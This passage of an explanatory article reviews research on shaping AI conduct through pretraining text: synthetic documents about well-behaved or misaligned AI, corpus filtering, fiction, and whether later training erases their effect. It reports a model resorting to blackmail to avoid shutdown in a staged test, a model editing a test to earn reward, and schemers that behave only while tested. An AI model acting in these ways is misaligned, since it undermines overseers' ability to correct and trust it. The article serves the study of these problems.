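| Well-behaved AI added at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% | 9% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. Doing both brought the base model's rate on the article questions down to 4 percent. After post-training, though, the extra filtering made little difference, helping with some instructions and hurting with others.

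Adding the good examples at the end worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, and used a tenth as much synthetic text. A developer can therefore try this on an existing model without repeating the pretraining.

The models trained on bad examples are harder to explain. The model trained on bad examples throughout was better behaved after post-training than the one trained on ordinary web text. The researchers suggest that early exposure made the bad behaviour easier to target in post-training, as in the experiment with 4chan posts. But when the bad examples came at the end of training, much of the damage survived post-training. The researchers don't have a full explanation, and each model is a single training run.

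The average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 49 percent to 45 percent with examples of well-behaved AI throughout training, and to 47 percent when the examples came at the end. Most of the larger drop came from two tests, easy science questions and everyday physics, which each fell by 11 points. Some of this is probably chance, since arithmetic scores fell in some of the models with added text and rose in others.

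### What the test questions can show

A model that guesses between two options picks the bad one half the time. So does a model that always picks the first option, because the researchers asked every question in both orders. The model trained on ordinary web text picked the bad option 45 percent of the time and also had the strongest tendency to pick the first option. Its score is therefore weak evidence that web text teaches models to behave badly, since it may only show that the model had no consistent preference. The models that scored 1 and 74 percent clearly did have one, so the added text changed how they answered.

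The models may have learned something fairly narrow. There were about 2,800 positive documents for every article question, so a model could score well on those questions because it had practically seen the answers. The textbook questions rule out simple memorising, because the rate on those fell from 40 to 6 percent. But the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same style, and the good option is usually easy to spot. GPT-5.2 picked the bad option less than 1 percent of the time when told to be good and 99 percent when told to be bad. A small model could do well by learning that an AI takes whichever option sounds more responsible.

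*Alignment Pretraining* also reports that, before post-training, the model with good examples scored lower on tests of manipulativeness and psychopathy, traits the synthetic documents did not cover. Post-training removed most of that difference, and broader personality traits hardly changed. Further training on Python and multiple-choice questions barely changed the models' choices. But when the researchers trained the models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, money or sport, all of them became broadly misaligned, and the good examples gave no protection.

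Developers can also reach similar scores without the synthetic documents. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, which had its own fuller post-training, picked the bad option 15 percent of the time without the instruction, and its predecessor did so 17 percent of the time. The best model in the experiment, trained on a filtered corpus with good examples added at the end, scored 12 percent. Both Olmo models are more capable, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that thorough post-training can provide some of the same benefit as good examples in the corpus.

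### Should a corpus mention AI risk at all?

Removing discussion of AI cut the rate on the article questions from 45 percent to 31, which is the best evidence for leaving it out. But the filter was crude, and it removed a news report on the ethics of military AI and a podcast advert for a networking course that appeared near a remark about "genocidal conflict". Better classifiers would make fewer such mistakes but would still remove sensible writing about risk along with the frightening stories.

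A model that had read nothing about AI risk would probably be less useful to a safety researcher, or to an official who wanted to know whether the risk was real. The filtered model did as well as the unfiltered one on MMLU, but the researchers didn't test what it knew about AI safety, where the loss would be greatest.

It might also fail to recognise its own misconduct. Suppose a model in reinforcement learning discovers that it can pass a programming test by editing the test. It might treat the trick as wrong if it has read that developers regard this as cheating. Otherwise, it knows only that the trick earned a reward. This is the same worry as with a model that knows nothing about fraud, except that here the model itself may be the culprit.

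Adding examples of well-behaved AI largely avoids the dilemma, because it works on an unfiltered corpus. The researchers still see a case for removing a few narrow topics, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when nobody is watching.

### Novels with a helpful AI in them

In January 2024, Dearnaley suggested writing such examples as fiction, under the name "aligned AI role-model fiction". People learn how to behave partly from characters they admire, and a model trained to predict text might do the same more directly. Fiction can also show an AI making hundreds of small decisions in a believable world, which a list of rules can't do.

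Aaron Silverbook's project Hyperstition AI generated 5,000 novels that retell out-of-copyright plots with a helpful AI companion (*Silicon Morality Plays*, Silverbook, 2025). One retells *Huckleberry Finn* with a companion that doesn't turn evil. Silverbook borrowed the plots because models are bad at ending stories at the right point. He reports in *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice* that a 5,000 dollar grant went towards generating about a billion tokens.

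*Special Persona Training* (Silverbook, 2026) describes another set of stories, none of them about AI. The 40,000 stories, each about 10,000 words long, feature angelic beings who are always good to people. They are set in places such as Song Dynasty China and Elizabethan England, and each illustrates three principles from Anthropic's published rules for its models. The beings' name is a made-up symbol, so a developer can tell the model that it is one of them without invoking what it has read about AI. Some principles were hard to dramatise. For example, a story about not being racist seemed to need a very racist villain.

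*Alignment Pretraining* tested both kinds of story in mid-training, and both did much worse than the synthetic documents. Still, telling the model it was one of the angelic beings lowered its rate compared with ordinary web text. Silverbook called the result mildly positive but became more pessimistic about fiction, and now expects short, repetitive and direct text to work better.

The comparison was not a fair test of fiction against non-fiction, because the synthetic documents described the same dilemmas as the test, and some of them were fiction. Most of a novel is plot and scenery, and a kind companion on a raft never has to decide whether to let engineers retrain it. Stories about that decision might have done better.

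### What a story can't settle

A reader of Dearnaley's later writing on the subject raised a deeper objection. A story about a well-behaved AI is equally consistent with an AI that only pretends to be good until it can safely stop. Treat training as a choice between those two explanations. Let G be the hypothesis that the AI is genuinely good, S that it is a schemer, and D the stories. Then

$$\frac{P(G\mid D)}{P(S\mid D)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(D\mid G)}{P(D\mid S)}$$

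If a schemer would have acted the same way in every story, the last fraction is 1 and the stories don't change the odds.

Dearnaley proposes writing stories in which the AI has been in use for years or even centuries and has passed up many obvious chances to seize power. If a scheming AI took each chance with a probability of 1 percent, passing up 300 chances would raise the odds that the AI is genuine rather than scheming by a factor of about 20. Waiting is also risky for a schemer, since people might find it out or a rival might move first, so it would be unlikely to wait indefinitely.

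The reader replied that the dangerous schemer is the one that acts only when it is convinced it isn't being tested. There will always be situations that nobody can write about in advance. One example is an AI encountering a sound argument against this whole method. Developers who had such an argument wouldn't be using the method, so they can't write a story showing how an AI would respond to it.

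Dearnaley's stories would be evidence against an impatient schemer, but they can't rule out a perfectly patient one. That matters only if training would produce a patient schemer. A model may well learn the simplest character that fits its training text, and a character with a secret exception is less simple than one without. This is a reason for some optimism, but nobody has shown that training works this way for a model capable of scheming so patiently.

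### Documents about a model's own character

Developers now write at length about how their own models should behave. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new "constitution" for Claude, which staff had previously called the "soul" document. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), the constitution is meant to help Claude reason about values in situations nobody anticipated.

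Anthropic also trains Claude on documents about the constitution. In 2025, the company found that its Opus 4 model would resort to blackmail in order to avoid being shut down in a staged test. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic now attributes the blackmail mainly to web text that portrays AI as evil and wanting to survive.

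Anthropic reported in May 2026 that training Claude on situations close to the test reduced the measured misconduct but did not reduce misconduct in a separate automated audit. The developer then still has the problem, but the test is less likely to reveal it. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved behaviour on tests very different from the training material. According to notes published with a Chinese translation of *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's account of the work, the blackmail rate fell from 65 percent to 19 percent. The notes also report that 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises people on ethical dilemmas helped as much as 84 million tokens of staged scenarios in which Claude is tempted to misbehave.

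Fiction seems to have worked for Anthropic but gave Silverbook disappointing results. Anthropic's models are far larger, and it combined the stories with documents that directly explain the character it wanted. The published figures don't separate the effect of the stories from that of the documents.

Such documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models, each on documents about a different set of rules, and then gave both the same post-training. The models ended up with different values. A few examples of good conduct fit many possible motives, and the documents seem to guide the model toward one of them.

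### What survives later training

The main experiment used no reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on heavily. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* added this step in March 2026. OpenAI trained copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its 2025 reasoning models, on 340 million tokens of the same positive documents, the same negative ones, or neither. All three then learned to reason about mathematics, code and other problems through reinforcement learning.

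On the original questions, the copies still differed in the expected order, though by less. On most tests of ordinary conversation, the copy trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. When the copies acted as agents, carrying out tasks with some freedom, they showed no clear difference on average. The researchers suspect that training on text about alignment, whether the examples are good or bad, makes the subject more prominent in the model, which then learns good behaviour more easily. If so, the AI's behaviour in the story matters less than the hypothesis requires. The researchers left out safety training to isolate the effect, so a normal assistant might have turned out differently.

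Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied what happens when later training conflicts with the documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained a model with 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter that shares out the work fairly, then on 8,192 examples in which the fair crew was also the cheapest. In later cases where the fair crew and the cheapest crew differed, the model chose the fair crew 90 percent of the time.

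The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2 percent) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the fair one, and the rate fell to 13 percent. In conversation, the model still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so interviewing it would not have revealed the change.

They also tested two clauses of the charter that the model had read about but never practised. It applied them 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that had never read the charter. The gap was smaller for a model with 27 billion parameters, at 37 percent against 26. The gains also shrank when the documents described these clauses without showing anyone applying them. This is a practical version of the objection to Dearnaley's stories, since a written character is supposed to guide a model in cases nobody demonstrated.

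In another model, replacing the worked examples with reinforcement learning cut the charter's effect from 34 percentage points to 8. When the researchers let the model reason in writing first, it sometimes quoted the charter and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

Assigning crews is very different from refusing to deceive people, and most of these results come from single training runs. As Baines and colleagues acknowledge, Anthropic found that its gains lasted through reinforcement learning, and developers may have better methods than the public ones. The results are consistent with each other if documents help mainly when later training encourages the same behavior. Real post-training often contains a few rewards for cheating that nobody noticed, and 2 percent is a plausible amount.

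Reinforcement learning can also teach good conduct directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios and saw improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas they hadn't trained on. A developer who can do this has less need for documents about well-behaved AI, but could use both.

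### How little text it takes

The synthetic text added at the end of training came to 500 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the training data. Even that may be more than necessary, because models that got such text during mid-training had usually reached their final rates early in that stage. Generating 500 million tokens with a model costs about $250 at the price the researchers paid, while hiring people to write as much at 10 cents a word would cost $37.5 million. Anthropic's set of documents and stories seems to have been smaller still. *Teaching Claude Why: The Buried Finding*, a commentary on the work, mentions about 12,000 stories and 30 million tokens, which people could write for a little over $2 million at the same rate.

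Adding a small amount of deliberately written text about well-behaved AI to a web-scale corpus may achieve much of the improvement in conduct that a wholly written corpus was meant to, while keeping the web's facts. It doesn't remove hazardous knowledge, which stays in the rest of the corpus. The same small amount of text about misaligned AI can also make conduct worse, and it raised one model's misalignment rate to 74 percent.

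Someone who still wants to write the whole corpus would have to include AI characters. Textbooks that never mention AI would resemble the filtered corpus, and the model trained on that corpus picked the bad option 31 percent of the time. Its answers on personality tests were also closer to chance, which the researchers attributed to a poor understanding of how an AI should behave. Post-training would then have to teach the model its whole character.
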